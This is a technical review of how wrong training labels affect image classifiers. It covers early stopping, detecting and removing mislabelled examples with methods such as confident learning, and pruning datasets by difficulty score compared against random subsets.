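Fitting wrong labels need not hurt a model, even when it learns them last. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) built a training set of 2,800 cats, 2,800 dogs and 1,400 cars from CIFAR-10, and gave each car a random label, "cat" or "dog". On new images of cats and dogs, small and shallow networks got worse late in training, as the standard account predicts. Large, deep networks did not, and they reached their best test accuracy after fitting every random label. The pattern also held when the researchers gave random labels to cats and dogs instead of cars.

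They explain how this can happen with a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training input through a fixed similarity function. When inputs have many dimensions, the similarity splits into two parts. A linear part of strength $\mu_1$ captures the rule that all examples share. The rest, of strength $\mu_\star$, works like private storage for each training example, where a random label can sit without affecting predictions elsewhere. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is random, early stopping helps exactly when

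$$\frac{\mu_1}{\mu_\star} > \left[\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right]^{-1/2}$$

The threshold does not depend on the number of examples. It is about 1.03 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and 0.44 at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, so early stopping is useful for more kernels when there is more noise. For one plotted kernel, the benefit of early stopping is at most a few tenths of a percentage point.

The comparison is only with earlier moments of the same run, so it doesn't show that wrong labels do no harm in such models. The formula for the lowest error that any of these kernels can reach also allows the comparison that matters for filtering. One case is a training set with five examples per input dimension and a fifth of the labels random, so that a tenth are wrong.

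| Training set | Lowest achievable error |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 16.8% |
| Random 90% of the pool | 17.7% |
| The 90% with correct labels | 12.0% |

Perfect removal of the wrong labels gives much better results than the random subset or the whole pool, even though early stopping does not help with the best kernel. The theory covers fixed kernels, and Boncoraglio and Zdeborová leave open how deep networks come to behave like the favourable kernels.

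### What survives inside a network that has memorised

In Liu and Lu's arithmetic task, networks learned the rule even when most training labels were wrong, but fitting those labels made their answers to new sums poor. The training set held half of the 12,769 possible sums, and at 80% noise only about 1,280 training sums had the right answer. After training, Liu and Lu split each hidden neuron's weights into periodic components and kept only the strongest. The reduced network was almost perfect on the test set, while the discarded components held most of the memorised errors.

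The extraction is of limited use because it depends on already knowing that modular addition has a periodic solution. A general-purpose method for separating "rule" neurons from "memory" neurons helped less, which suggests that the rule and the memorised data are spread over the same neurons.

Ketha and Ramaswamy found something similar in image networks. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on each layer's activations, using only the corrupted training labels. After the peak, the best probes usually lost less accuracy than the network did. Copying one type of probe into the network's last layer improved test accuracy in many cases, without further training. However, some of the probes' accuracy comes from the probes themselves and the data. Probes on *untrained* networks already scored well above chance, and in some early layers of one network at high corruption, they beat the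 trained network's best accuracy.

In the addition task of Du and colleagues, the model ended training able to reproduce the wrong labels almost perfectly, yet it still got nearly every new sum right. The same held for two-step questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When the model was given a mislabelled sum, the correct answer was still partly readable in a middle layer, and the wrong one took over only in the last layer. Erasing the intermediate step (the mentor's name) from the model's activations also worsened its recall of the memorised wrong answers, because the model had built these exceptions on top of the general rule.

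The noise rate probably explains much of the difference between the results of the two arithmetic studies. Du and colleagues got similar results at noise rates of 2%, 5% and 10%, and expect generalisation to collapse at higher rates. But the studies also differ in architecture, training-set size and task, so comparing them does not show the effect of the noise rate alone.

### Which factors the evidence isolates

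The strongest evidence concerns noise rate and data size. Rolnick and colleagues varied the ratio of noisy to clean labels while keeping the number of clean labels fixed, then varied the number of clean labels while keeping the ratio fixed. Most other experiments that vary the noise rate, including those of Zhang and of Ketha and Ramaswamy, replace clean labels with wrong ones. This also reduces the number of clean labels, so the results overstate how much performance a model could recover if the wrong labels were removed.

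Rolnick and colleagues trained models on MNIST with 20 noisy labels per clean one, making one wrong class steadily more common while keeping everything else the same. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that class was nearly as common as the true one, as the margin between the two would suggest. Errors that favoured easily confused classes did slightly less harm than errors that favoured random classes. The harm also depends on which images carry the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, mislabelled pictures from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 pictures, and images of pure static did not reduce it.

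All of these errors are fixed before training starts. Flipping a few labels afresh at every step is a different procedure, which can suppress memorisation and improve generalisation, as Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) prove for a two-layer network in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*

The harm from human labelling errors is harder to judge. Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 with 50% synthetic errors and on a version with about 40% errors made by human annotators. They tracked how many independent directions the examples' gradients spread over, a number that rises while a network memorises. In both cases, about 95 of the 100 examples that contributed most to the rise were mislabelled. With human errors, the rise began on average 29 epochs before test accuracy started to drop, so these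 networks also memorise before their accuracy declines. The comparison does not show whether 40% human errors reduce accuracy more than 40% random ones. They might well, because people tend to mislabel the same ambiguous images, which makes their errors systematic.

Wrong labels generally harmed larger models less. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová varied the number of parameters from about one per training example to about 100, and Liu and Lu widened their network from 17 to 4,097 hidden neurons. In Liu and Lu's experiment, accuracy fell near the size at which the network could only just fit every label, then rose again in larger networks. Stronger weight decay moved that low point to larger networks. Filtering may therefore help most when a model is barely large enough to memorise its data, though none of these experiments tested filtering.

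The networks of Du, of Liu and Lu, and of Ketha and Ramaswamy all started from random weights, and none of the studies compares a pretrained model with an untrained one on the same noisy labels. A pretrained model already has many of the shared patterns that an untrained one learns in its early epochs, so wrong labels could do it less harm, or it could start memorising sooner.

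## Experiments that remove wrong labels, with random removal as the control

The experiments so far added wrong labels and measured how much accuracy a network lost. The opposite experiment starts from a dataset that already has wrong labels, removes the examples that look mislabelled and trains again. It needs a matched random subset as a control and a way to find wrong labels without knowing the right ones.

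### Finding wrong labels with confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2021), in *Confident Learning*, compare each label with the prediction of a model that did not train on that example. They assume that the noise is class-dependent. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out the procedure, which comes down to six steps:

1. Split the dataset into, say, four parts. Train a model on three of them and record its predicted probabilities on the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction. No model has had the chance to memorise the labels that it judges.
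2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over all the examples labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each example, look for classes whose predicted probability exceeds their threshold. If there are several, take the most probable. If there are none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each pair of given label and confidently predicted class. The pairs that differ are likely swaps.
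5. Scale the counts up, so that the total for each given label matches the number of examples that carry it. This gives an estimate of how many labels of each kind are wrong.
6. Remove that many examples, starting with those whose labels the predictions contradict most.

Suppose the threshold is 0.8 for dogs and 0.6 for cats. An image labelled "dog" with predicted probabilities of 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog exceeds the cat threshold, so it counts as a likely cat. An image labelled "cat" with 0.55 for dog and 0.45 for cat exceeds neither threshold, so it is not counted, even though the model's top prediction contradicts the label. Separate thresholds correct for models that are more confident about some classes than others.

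If 600 of 1,000 images labelled "dog" exceed the dog threshold, 150 exceed the cat threshold and 250 exceed neither, the method estimates that $1000 \times 150/750 = 200$ of the images are cats. One version of the method removes the 200 images with the lowest predicted probability of "dog".

Pickler and colleagues tested how well such methods find errors. They let each method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, and measured the share of wrong labels that it missed. On CIFAR-10 with 20% pair-flip noise, this version of confident learning missed 33%, while the method with the steadiest results missed 6%. That method uses a single training run, averages each example's predicted probabilities over all epochs, and measures how far the given label's average falls below the highest average among the other labels. On human labels with a noise rate of about 40%, confident learning missed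 16.5% and the single-run method missed 12.6%.

Confident learning needs predictions for each example from models that were not trained on it. On a less noisy set of human labels, with 9% wrong, it missed 37% of the errors with such predictions and 77% without them.

Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, draw a very large number of random subsets and, for each example, average the cross-validation error of the subsets that contain it. This average should be slightly higher for mislabelled examples. With 1,000 examples, a fifth of them mislabelled, and subsets of about 400, the subsets that contain a given wrong label have an average noise rate only about 0.15 percentage points higher than those that contain a given right one.

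### Why the loss stops working

The simplest detector uses the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label. A wrong label has a high loss while the network still predicts the true class. Once the network has memorised the wrong label, the label's loss is close to 0, like that of a correct label.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, tracked this on the noisiest human labels of CIFAR-10, about 40% of which are wrong. They fine-tuned ViT-S, a small vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and scored detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong label as more suspicious than a random right one (0.5 for guessing). The loss had an AUC of 0.98 after two epochs and 0.76 after 40, when the network reproduced 99% of the wrong labels. The share of training images on which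 the network's prediction contradicted the label fell from 39.5%, almost exactly the true noise rate, to 0.6%.

Pickler and colleagues found that last-epoch loss still worked fairly well, but they had stopped training at the epoch with the best validation accuracy. Someone who inherits a fully trained model can't choose when to stop. Confident learning avoids this problem by training new models, which takes more computation.

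Li and colleagues instead use a quantity that memorisation leaves intact. The gradient of an example's loss indicates how training on that example would change each parameter. It factorises as

$$\nabla \ell_i(y) = -(1-p_y)\,\nabla \varphi_i^y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y$, and $\varphi_i^y$ measures how far the network's score for $y$ exceeds a weighted average of its scores for the other classes. Memorising a label drives $1-p_y$ towards zero and so shrinks the whole gradient, but it does not erase the pattern of which parameters the example pulls on. Dividing the absolute gradient by its total size cancels the factor $1-p_y$ and leaves the pattern, which Li and colleagues call the allocation.

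The label-swap audit averages the allocations of all examples with the same label. For each example, it finds the closest other class and recomputes the allocation as if the example had that label. It flags the example if the new allocation matches the new class's average better than the old allocation matched the old class's average. A cat labelled "dog" has the image content of a cat and the error signal of a dog label, so it resembles neither group until the audit relabels it "cat". After 40 epochs on the same noisy labels, the audit's AUC was 0.965.

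The detector works less well on text. Its average AUC across nine settings with language models was 0.72, compared with 0.53 to 0.58 for other detectors that use only the final model.

### Removing the flagged examples and training again

Li and colleagues then tested whether removal improves generalisation. They trained two pretrained networks on each of 11 noisy versions of image datasets, six with labels from people or the web and five with symmetric noise. For each of the 22 combinations, they audited the trained network, removed the flagged examples and retrained from the same starting point with the same training settings. As a control, they removed the same number of examples at random. They ran everything five times.

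Removing the flagged examples raised test accuracy in all 22 settings, by 11.5 points on average. Removing random examples changed accuracy by between −1.7 and +1.8 points. On clean labels, the audit flagged at most 1.2% of the training set, and retraining without those examples changed accuracy by at most 0.13 points.

The four settings with 60% symmetric noise raise the average a lot, with gains of 28 to 47 points. The median gain is about 5.5 points, and the smallest is 0.3, in a setting where only 5% of the labels were wrong.

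The filtered sets beat both the whole pool and the random subsets. The pretrained networks had more images than they needed, so shrinking the set barely reduced performance. This would not hold in a task where every halving of the data lowers performance by several points.

With the noisiest human labels, 4,000 of 10,000 examples are mislabelled. The audit finds 72% of these, or 2,880, and 97% of its flags are correct, so it removes about 2,970 examples, including 90 with correct labels. Of the 7,030 left, 1,120 are still mislabelled. The filter has removed about 30% of the data and cut the noise rate from 40% to 16%.

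The next table shows the test accuracy of ViT-S on these labels after several kinds of removal. The noise rates are calculated from the reported numbers of removed examples and the proportions that were mislabelled.

| Training set | Retention rate | Labels still wrong | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100% | 40% | 72.1% |
| Matched random subset | 70% | 40% | 73.0% |
| Highest-loss examples removed | 70% | 28% | 81.0% |
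| Label-swap flags removed | 70% | 16% | 89.1% |
| Confident learning's flags removed | 65% | 12% | 90.5% |
| Whole pool with correct labels | 100% | 0% | 98.4% |

Accuracy rises as the remaining noise falls. Even the loss, a poor detector by this stage, recovers nine points.

Over the 11 settings with ViT-S, average accuracy was 77.3% for the whole pool, 85.8% after removal by loss, 90.2% after removal by the audit and 90.3% after removal by confident learning. The audit's advantage over confident learning is therefore speed. Confident learning required training four extra models, which took about 23 minutes, while the audit checked 5,000 images in 14 seconds.

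Confident learning also removed more examples, up to 2.8 times as many, and a smaller share of them were mislabelled (85% against 94%). It still gave slightly higher accuracy on all six datasets with human or web labels. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, it removed 34% of the data and reached 78.9% accuracy, while the audit removed 21% and reached 75.7%. On Food-101N, a set of web-labelled food photographs, more than half of the examples it removed were correctly labelled, yet it matched the audit's accuracy. When correct examples are plentiful, keeping a mislabelled example reduces accuracy more than discarding a correctly labelled one.

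These gains are large partly because Li and colleagues deliberately trained the baseline network well past its best test accuracy, so that it would memorise the wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with 60% symmetric noise, its final test accuracy was 48%. After two epochs, though, its predictions had disagreed with 61.0% of the training labels, and 58.4% of all the training labels were wrong. A network that nearly always predicted the true class would disagree with about that many labels, so early stopping would probably have recovered much of the 47-point gain. The random control shows that it matters which examples are removed, but it does not show how much removal adds to well-timed early stopping.

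### A dataset on which no removal helped

Dobles Montalvan, Mohsen and de Weerd (2026), in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction*, got the opposite result. Their dataset describes 870,514 Android apps by metadata such as permissions, ratings and the time since the last update. An app is labelled "removed" if it had disappeared from the store by a second observation and "stable" otherwise.

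The model is meant to predict which apps Google takes down for breaking its rules, but the label records only whether an app was removed. A harmless game withdrawn by its developer is therefore labelled "removed", while a spam app that Google has not yet caught is labelled "stable".

They used three detectors:

- Isolation Forest flags apps that are unusual among those with the same label. Its setting fixed the share at 5%.
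- Neighbourhood Disagreement flags an app if most of its five nearest neighbours have the opposite label. It flagged 27%.
- Prediction Inconsistency flags an app if a logistic regression that did not train on it predicts the opposite label. It flagged 30%.

All three agreed on only 7,598 apps, under 1% of the dataset. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues took each set of flagged apps out of the 609,359 training apps, retrained the prediction model and tested it on an unchanged test set. In this table, AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen removed app above a randomly chosen stable one.

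| Apps removed from training | Number | Test AUC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.7908 | |
| Flagged by all three detectors | 5,288 | 0.7899 | −0.0009 |
| Isolation Forest | 30,430 | 0.7882 | −0.0026 |
| Neighbourhood Disagreement | 162,690 | 0.7852 | −0.0056 |
| Prediction Inconsistency | 185,451 | 0.7681 | −0.0227 |
| Flagged by at least one detector | 275,254 | 0.7690 | −0.0218 |

No removal improved the AUC with either training procedure, or with stricter or looser detector settings. The smallest differences could be due to chance, since Dobles Montalvan and colleagues ran no significance tests.

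They also did not remove random apps as a control, so the table alone does not show whether the results come from which apps were removed or from having less data. At other training sizes, the unfiltered model's AUC was 0.7924 with 25,000 apps, 0.7938 with 50,000 and 0.7941 with 100,000. Since quadrupling the data added less than 0.002, removing 185,451 of 609,359 apps at random should barely lower the AUC. Prediction Inconsistency lowered it by 0.0227, so its choice of apps was probably worse than a random choice.

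Dobles Montalvan and colleagues give three reasons for the null result. One is that the apps flagged by all three detectors, which are the most likely to be mislabelled, are too few to change a score computed over 261,155 test apps, even if all their labels are wrong.

The second reason is that the larger flagged sets contain many hard but correctly labelled apps, which the model needs. The Google Play data differs most from CIFAR in this respect. A network trained on clean CIFAR-10 labels classifies 98% of test images correctly, so a label that doesn't match the image is very probably an error. App metadata leaves the outcome uncertain, and many correctly labelled apps look like typical members of the other class. If a detector flags every surprising label, filtering removes these natural exceptions along with the errors, and the model becomes overconfident in the general rule.

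Third, the test labels come from the same source as the training labels, so a model that predicted rule-breaking perfectly would still lose points for every harmless app that its developer withdrew.

It is also uncertain how many of the flagged labels are wrong. Dobles Montalvan and colleagues trained a model on only the apps flagged by all three detectors. Its test AUC was 0.25, far below chance, which they took as evidence that the labels were systematically inconsistent. But two of the detectors select apps because their labels run against the general pattern, so a model trained on those apps would learn a reversed pattern even if every label were correct.

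Two malware scanners provide better evidence. Among removed apps that both scanners also judged harmful, apps flagged by all three detectors appeared at 0.43 times the expected rate under the strictest criterion, as would be expected if many of the flagged apps had been withdrawn voluntarily.

### Wrong labels in the test set

Standard benchmarks have wrong test labels too. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used confident learning to flag suspicious labels in ten of these test sets and asked people to check them. They estimate that at least 3.3% of the labels are wrong on average, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

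Removing or correcting these labels did not change how the models ranked, but the ranking would change if errors were more common. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the smaller network ResNet-18 overtakes ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled test examples rises by 6%.

Label errors in the test set can reverse the result of a filtering study if they are systematic and shared with the training set, because a model then scores higher by reproducing the label source's errors. Random label errors in the test set only make the difference between two models harder to detect.

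The linear model of Dohmatob and colleagues, described earlier, illustrates this. With unlimited data, the classifier trained on the whole pool has a true error of 14.4%, and the one trained on the easiest half has 4.0%. If the same flawed source also labels the test set, the whole-pool classifier agrees with every test label and appears to make no errors. The filtered classifier's decision boundary lies between the true boundary and the source's, so it appears to be wrong on 14.4 − 4.0 = 10.4% of the test examples. The test therefore makes filtering look harmful, even though filtering cuts the true error by more than two thirds.

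Dobles Montalvan and colleagues acknowledge that the Google Play result could partly be an artefact of this kind, and propose checking a sample of the flagged apps by hand to build a corrected test set.

### Removing or relabelling

After a detector flags an example, researchers can remove it, correct its label, or drop only the label and use the input for semi-supervised learning. Pickler and colleagues assume that an expert corrects every flagged label. A false alarm then wastes some of the expert's time, whereas removal would discard a good example.

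In the earlier example of 10,000 images, if an expert checked the 2,970 flagged images and corrected their wrong labels, the full set would still have 1,120 wrong labels, a noise rate of 11%. Removing the flagged images instead would leave the same 1,120 wrong labels among 7,030 images, a noise rate of 16%.

Relabelling without an expert is less reliable. On the human labels of CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues' audit proposes the true class for 77% to 93% of the wrong labels. If it does so for 85% of the wrong labels it flags, 432 of them stay wrong, and the 90 correct labels flagged by mistake become wrong. With the wrong labels the audit missed, that makes about 1,640 wrong labels in 10,000, or 16%. At that accuracy, automatic relabelling gives the same noise rate as removal and keeps all the images.

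With 100 classes, the proposed labels are less accurate, and removing the flagged examples leaves a cleaner set than relabelling them. On the human labels of CIFAR-100, the audit finds 45% of the wrong labels and proposes the true class for 39% to 65% of those it finds. At the midpoint of that range, about 31% of labels are still wrong after relabelling, compared with 27% after removal.

With two classes, detecting a wrong label also reveals the correct one. In *Adaptive Label Error Detection*, Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) use this to correct labels on medical images. They take the features a trained network computes just before its final layer, fit a bell-shaped distribution to each class with a method that tolerates outliers, and swap the label of any image that fits the other class much better. In one example, further training on the corrected labels reduced test errors by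 33.8%.

They reason that wrong labels distort a network's last layer more than the features beneath it. This may depend on how long the network has trained. In Li and colleagues' fully trained networks, a simpler detector that used the same kind of features found at most 7% of the wrong labels.

On the Google Play data, which has two classes, relabelling did no better than removal. Swapping the labels of the apps flagged by all three detectors changed the AUC by −0.0006, and swapping labels in larger sets on which the detectors agreed changed it by +0.0001 and −0.0055.

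Removal and relabelling do not fix the errors that detectors miss, which are mostly on ambiguous images. Li and colleagues gave each image in one dataset the label chosen by a single random annotator. In that dataset, 62% of the wrong labels were on images where fewer than 90% of annotators chose the true class. The audit detected 11% to 18% of these errors and 39% of the others. Likewise, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning flags on CIFAR-10 do not match well with those that people recognise. A cleaned dataset can therefore have a much lower noise rate than the original, but the wrong labels left in it are more systematic.

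## Pruning benchmark datasets by score, and why random subsets are hard to beat

Most pruning methods keep the examples that the detectors in the last section remove, which are those whose labels disagree with a model's predictions. Researchers designed these methods for curated datasets with few wrong labels, where an image that a network misclassifies is probably unusual rather than mislabelled, and where the thousandth clear photograph of a dog adds almost nothing.

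### How difficulty scores work

Researchers first train one or more networks on the whole pool, often for only a few epochs, and use them to give every example a difficulty score. They rank the examples, discard those below a cut-off, and train a new network from random weights on the rest. Four scores are common:

- EL2N, from Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, measures the error in a network's predicted probabilities. If an image labelled "dog" gets 0.7 for dog, 0.2 for cat and 0.1 for truck, the score is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.2^2+0.1^2} \approx 0.37$. If it gets 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the score is about 1.21. Paul and colleagues average it over ten networks.
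- GraNd, from the same paper, is the average size of the gradient of an example's loss. Leaving an example out of a training step changes how fast the loss falls on any other example by at most a constant times this size. A low score therefore guarantees little influence, but a high score does not guarantee much. EL2N is a cheaper approximation.
- The forgetting score, from Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counts how often a network classifies an example correctly and then gets it wrong the next time it trains on it. Examples that it never learns rank as the hardest.
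- The cluster score, from Sorscher and colleagues, needs no labels. A network pretrained without labels turns each image into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups these lists into clusters, and the score is the distance to the nearest cluster centre.

Toneva and colleagues found that 31.3% of the CIFAR-10 training images were never forgotten in any of five training runs. These were typically obvious images, such as a plane against a clear sky. On MNIST, whose digits are easier to classify, the share was 91.7%. Paul and colleagues trained on only the half of CIFAR-10 with the highest EL2N scores and got slightly higher test accuracy than with the whole dataset. They also reported that GraNd works before any training, but Kirsch (2023), in *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?*, traced that result to a software bug, and Paul and colleagues have since corrected it. Their other main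 results held up.

### The claim that pruning can beat power-law scaling

Sorscher and colleagues studied how error falls as the kept set grows, starting with a perceptron, a linear classifier. A "teacher" perceptron defines the correct labels for many random inputs. A briefly trained "probe" perceptron, whose boundary makes an angle $\theta$ with the teacher's, then scores each example by its margin, or how far the input lies on the correct side of the probe's boundary. Examples with small or negative margins are hard. A new perceptron trains on the hardest fraction $f$ of the pool.

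With a random subset, test error falls in proportion to one over the number of examples. Each new random example tends to be less informative than the one before, because the earlier examples usually already determine its label. Examples near the boundary remain informative. If the probe is perfect ($\theta = 0$) and $f$ is fixed, keeping the hardest examples makes error fall exponentially at first, but the curve eventually returns to the same power law. Sustaining the exponential decline requires keeping a smaller fraction of the pool as the pool grows.

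Pruning therefore beats the power law between error and the size of the *kept* set. The pool has to grow faster than the kept set, and researchers still have to collect and score the whole pool.

When the pool is small, keeping the hardest examples does worse than random selection, and keeping the easiest does better than keeping the hardest. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary lies, which is all a small dataset can establish. Sorscher and colleagues also saw the better choice between hard and easy examples change with pool size on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. In the keep-hard and keep-easy theorem described earlier, that choice depends on the quality of the label source instead.

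The exponential curve also requires a very accurate pruning score. A probe at an angle of 10 degrees to the teacher misclassifies only about 6% of inputs, yet keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the probe misclassifies about 11% of inputs and the limit rises to 46%. On SVHN, the curve returned to a power law when the scores came from a network trained for four epochs, but not when they came from one trained for 40.

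Error fell faster than a power law on CIFAR-10, SVHN and ImageNet. But most of the scores did poorly on ImageNet, and only a few matched the accuracy of training on the full pool with about 80% of the images. The cluster score was as good as the best label-based score until only 70–80% of the images were kept. Every score also discarded far more images from some classes than from others, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance the classes. The results were much stronger for a network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning it on 10% of CIFAR-10 matched or beat fine-tuning on the whole dataset.

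### Scores against random subsets

Guo, Zhao and Bai (2022), in *DeepCore*, reimplemented a dozen selection methods and tested them under identical settings. They trained ResNet-18 on subsets that each had the same number of images from every class. Training always lasted 200 epochs, so smaller subsets got fewer updates. The table shows test accuracy in percent for two of the scores.

| Kept images | CIFAR-10, 10% kept | CIFAR-10, 30% | CIFAR-10, 50% | ImageNet, 1% kept | ImageNet, 10% | ImageNet, 30% |
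|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 75.7 | 90.2 | 93.3 | 8.9 | 52.1 | 64.1 |
| Most often forgotten | 67.0 | 91.7 | 94.1 | 14.0 | 55.1 | 62.5 |
| Highest GraNd | 52.7 | 91.2 | 94.6 | 18.1 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

The full pools gave 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 69.5% on ImageNet, more than any subset in the table. On CIFAR-10, the scores beat random selection by about a point at 30% and 50%, but did much worse than it at 10%. On ImageNet, both scores beat random selection at 1%, but no method did at 30%.

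When Guo and colleagues used the forgetting score to choose 10% of CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 72.6% with scores from two epochs of training to 42.0% with scores from 200. After two epochs no image can have more than one forgetting event, so most images are tied. Selection among tied images is close to random, which is probably why the two-epoch scores did so well.

Some of the other results need rechecking. Liu and Han (2026), in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, fixed nine errors in the *DeepCore* code. The most serious affected Herding, a method that adds images one at a time so that the average features of the kept set stay close to the pool's. A sign error made the code add the farthest image instead of the nearest. Correcting it raised Herding's accuracy with 10% of CIFAR-10 from 66.4% to 72.2%. None of the errors that change accuracy involves the two scores in the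 table.

### How selection changes the training distribution

Hard examples can mislead a model even when every label is correct, because they are not a fair sample of the data. Suppose a bank has records of 1,000 low-risk loans, of which customers repaid 900, and 1,000 medium-risk loans, of which they repaid 600. The best prediction for both groups is "repaid", which is right for 75% of loans. A good scoring model gives repayment probabilities of 0.9 for low-risk loans and 0.6 for medium-risk loans. The difficulty of a record is one minus the probability the scoring model gave to the actual outcome.

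| Records | Number | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, defaulted | 100 | 0.9 |
| Medium-risk, defaulted | 400 | 0.6 |
| Medium-risk, repaid | 600 | 0.4 |
| Low-risk, repaid | 900 | 0.1 |

If the bank keeps the hardest 55%, the first three rows remain. Every low-risk loan in the kept set has defaulted, so a new model learns to predict default for low-risk customers and is right for only 35% of new loans. If the bank keeps the hardest 25%, every loan left is a default, so the model predicts default for everyone and is right 25% of the time. A random 25% would still contain about three repaid loans for every default, and a model trained on it would be right 75% of the time. A larger pool does not help, because the proportions stay the same.

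Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, turn this into a general argument. In a very large pool, keeping the top fraction $r$ by score amounts to keeping every example that falls in a fixed region $A_r$. The average loss that training minimises then approaches

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(Z,w)\,\big|\,Z\in A_r\big]$$

where $Z$ is a random example, $w$ stands for the model's parameters and $\ell$ is the loss. The test measures $\mathbb{E}[\ell(Z,w)]$ over all examples, and the parameters that minimise one average need not minimise the other. A random subset has no such problem, because its average loss approaches the right quantity at any retention rate.

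One of their theorems covers two-class problems in which the score uses the label and some inputs can carry either label, as with the loans. If the family of models is flexible enough, pruning by score below some retention rate gives a worse model than random selection, however large the pool. A second theorem shows that almost any score, with or without labels, fails in the same way on some data distribution. Scores that ignore labels cannot swap the proportions as in the loan example, but they can leave whole regions of inputs without examples, so the kept set does not constrain the model's answers there.

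The figure of about 30% for the retention rate at which pruning starts to fail comes from experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, not from the theorems. Below that rate, GraNd and two uncertainty-based scores did worse than random selection. The theory also assumes that the model's size stays fixed as the data grow, so it does not cover networks with more parameters than training examples.

The first theorem is consistent with the perceptron result because the theorem's condition fails in the perceptron model, where the teacher gives every input a single label with certainty. Ayed and Hayou themselves found that GraNd could beat the power law on synthetic data with a linear rule and certain labels, given enough data. GraNd did poorly on their nonlinear and noisy datasets when the retention rate was low.

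### When the hard examples are mislabelled

Wrong labels strengthen the effect, because mislabelled examples are among the hardest to fit. When Toneva and colleagues changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random, the most forgotten images were the mislabelled ones, and every mislabelled image was forgotten at least once or never learnt. If a filter ranked all the mislabelled images as hardest and kept the hardest 30% of that dataset, two thirds of the kept labels would be wrong, compared with about a fifth in a random subset.

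Paul and colleagues found that leaving out a small share of the highest-scoring examples improved accuracy, more so when they corrupted labels. When they pruned heavily, leaving out these examples helped even with the original labels.

### Repairs that mix in easier or random examples

Ayed and Hayou's repair is to choose some of the kept examples at random. A filter that keeps 1,000 examples from a pool of 10,000 might take the 900 hardest and draw the other 100 at random from the remaining 9,100. Each random example then gets a weight of 91 in the loss, since it represents 91 examples. This makes the weighted average loss of the kept set an unbiased estimate of the average loss over the pool.

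However, the 100 random examples carry 91% of the total weight, so the result depends heavily on which ones are drawn. In the logistic-regression experiment that used this recipe, random selection still did better at a retention rate of 10%. At higher rates, the repaired GraNd needed only a third to a half as much data as random selection to reach the same error. On CIFAR images, repaired scores beat random selection at low retention rates for some mixtures of hard and random examples, but the advantage was not always significant and the right mixture was hard to find.

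Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Coverage-centric Coreset Selection for High Pruning Rates*, first remove a share of the hardest examples, many of which may be mislabelled. They then divide the remaining range of scores into 50 equal-width bands and draw about the same number of examples at random from each, taking all the examples in bands that have too few. They do not weight the examples. The next table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, using the forgetting score. Every model got the same number of updates.

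| Selection | 50% kept | 30% kept | 10% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.4 | 90.9 | 79.0 |
| Most often forgotten | 95.3 | 90.6 | 34.0 |
| Bands only | 95.1 | 90.8 | 59.4 |
| Removal of the hardest only | 88.5 | 85.6 | 80.6 |
| Both | 95.0 | 93.0 | 85.7 |

At 10% retention, the combination beats random selection by almost seven points, whereas plain hard-example pruning trailed it by 45. On ImageNet, the same method with a different score reached 57.4% at this retention rate, better than random selection (52.3%) but still far below the full pool (73.5%).

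Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse of hard-example pruning to poor coverage, which they measure as the average distance from a test image to the nearest kept image. With 10% of the images kept, this distance is 0.589 for random selection, 0.631 for the most forgotten images and 0.592 for the combined method. The combined method is much more accurate than random selection despite slightly worse coverage, so coverage measured this way explains at most part of the collapse.

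The best share of hard examples to remove depends on how much of the dataset is kept. On CIFAR-10, removing none worked best when half the images were kept, and removing the hardest 30% of the pool worked best when a tenth were kept. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation for Classification* (2026) reports the same trend at more extreme settings on ImageNet and two subsets of it. Removing about 90% of the images, hardest first, worked best when selecting 10 images per class, and removing 50–70% worked best for 50 per class. Finding the best share requires repeated training runs, which random selection does not need.

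### What newer studies have changed

Several studies since 2025 change how the scores are computed. In *UNSEEN* (2025), models score only examples they did not train on, as in confident learning. Moderately strong models worked best for scoring, because strong ones fit hard and easy examples alike and weak ones had not learned the basics of each class. *Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (2026) matches the scoring network's training time to the compute available for the final model. This worked at least as well as a compute-intensive search for the best score.

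*Dataset Pruning from First Principles* (2026) chooses subsets whose averages are unbiased estimates of averages over the pool and vary as little as possible. It does this without using difficulty, labels or training. Ayed and Hayou also restored unbiasedness, but by weighting.

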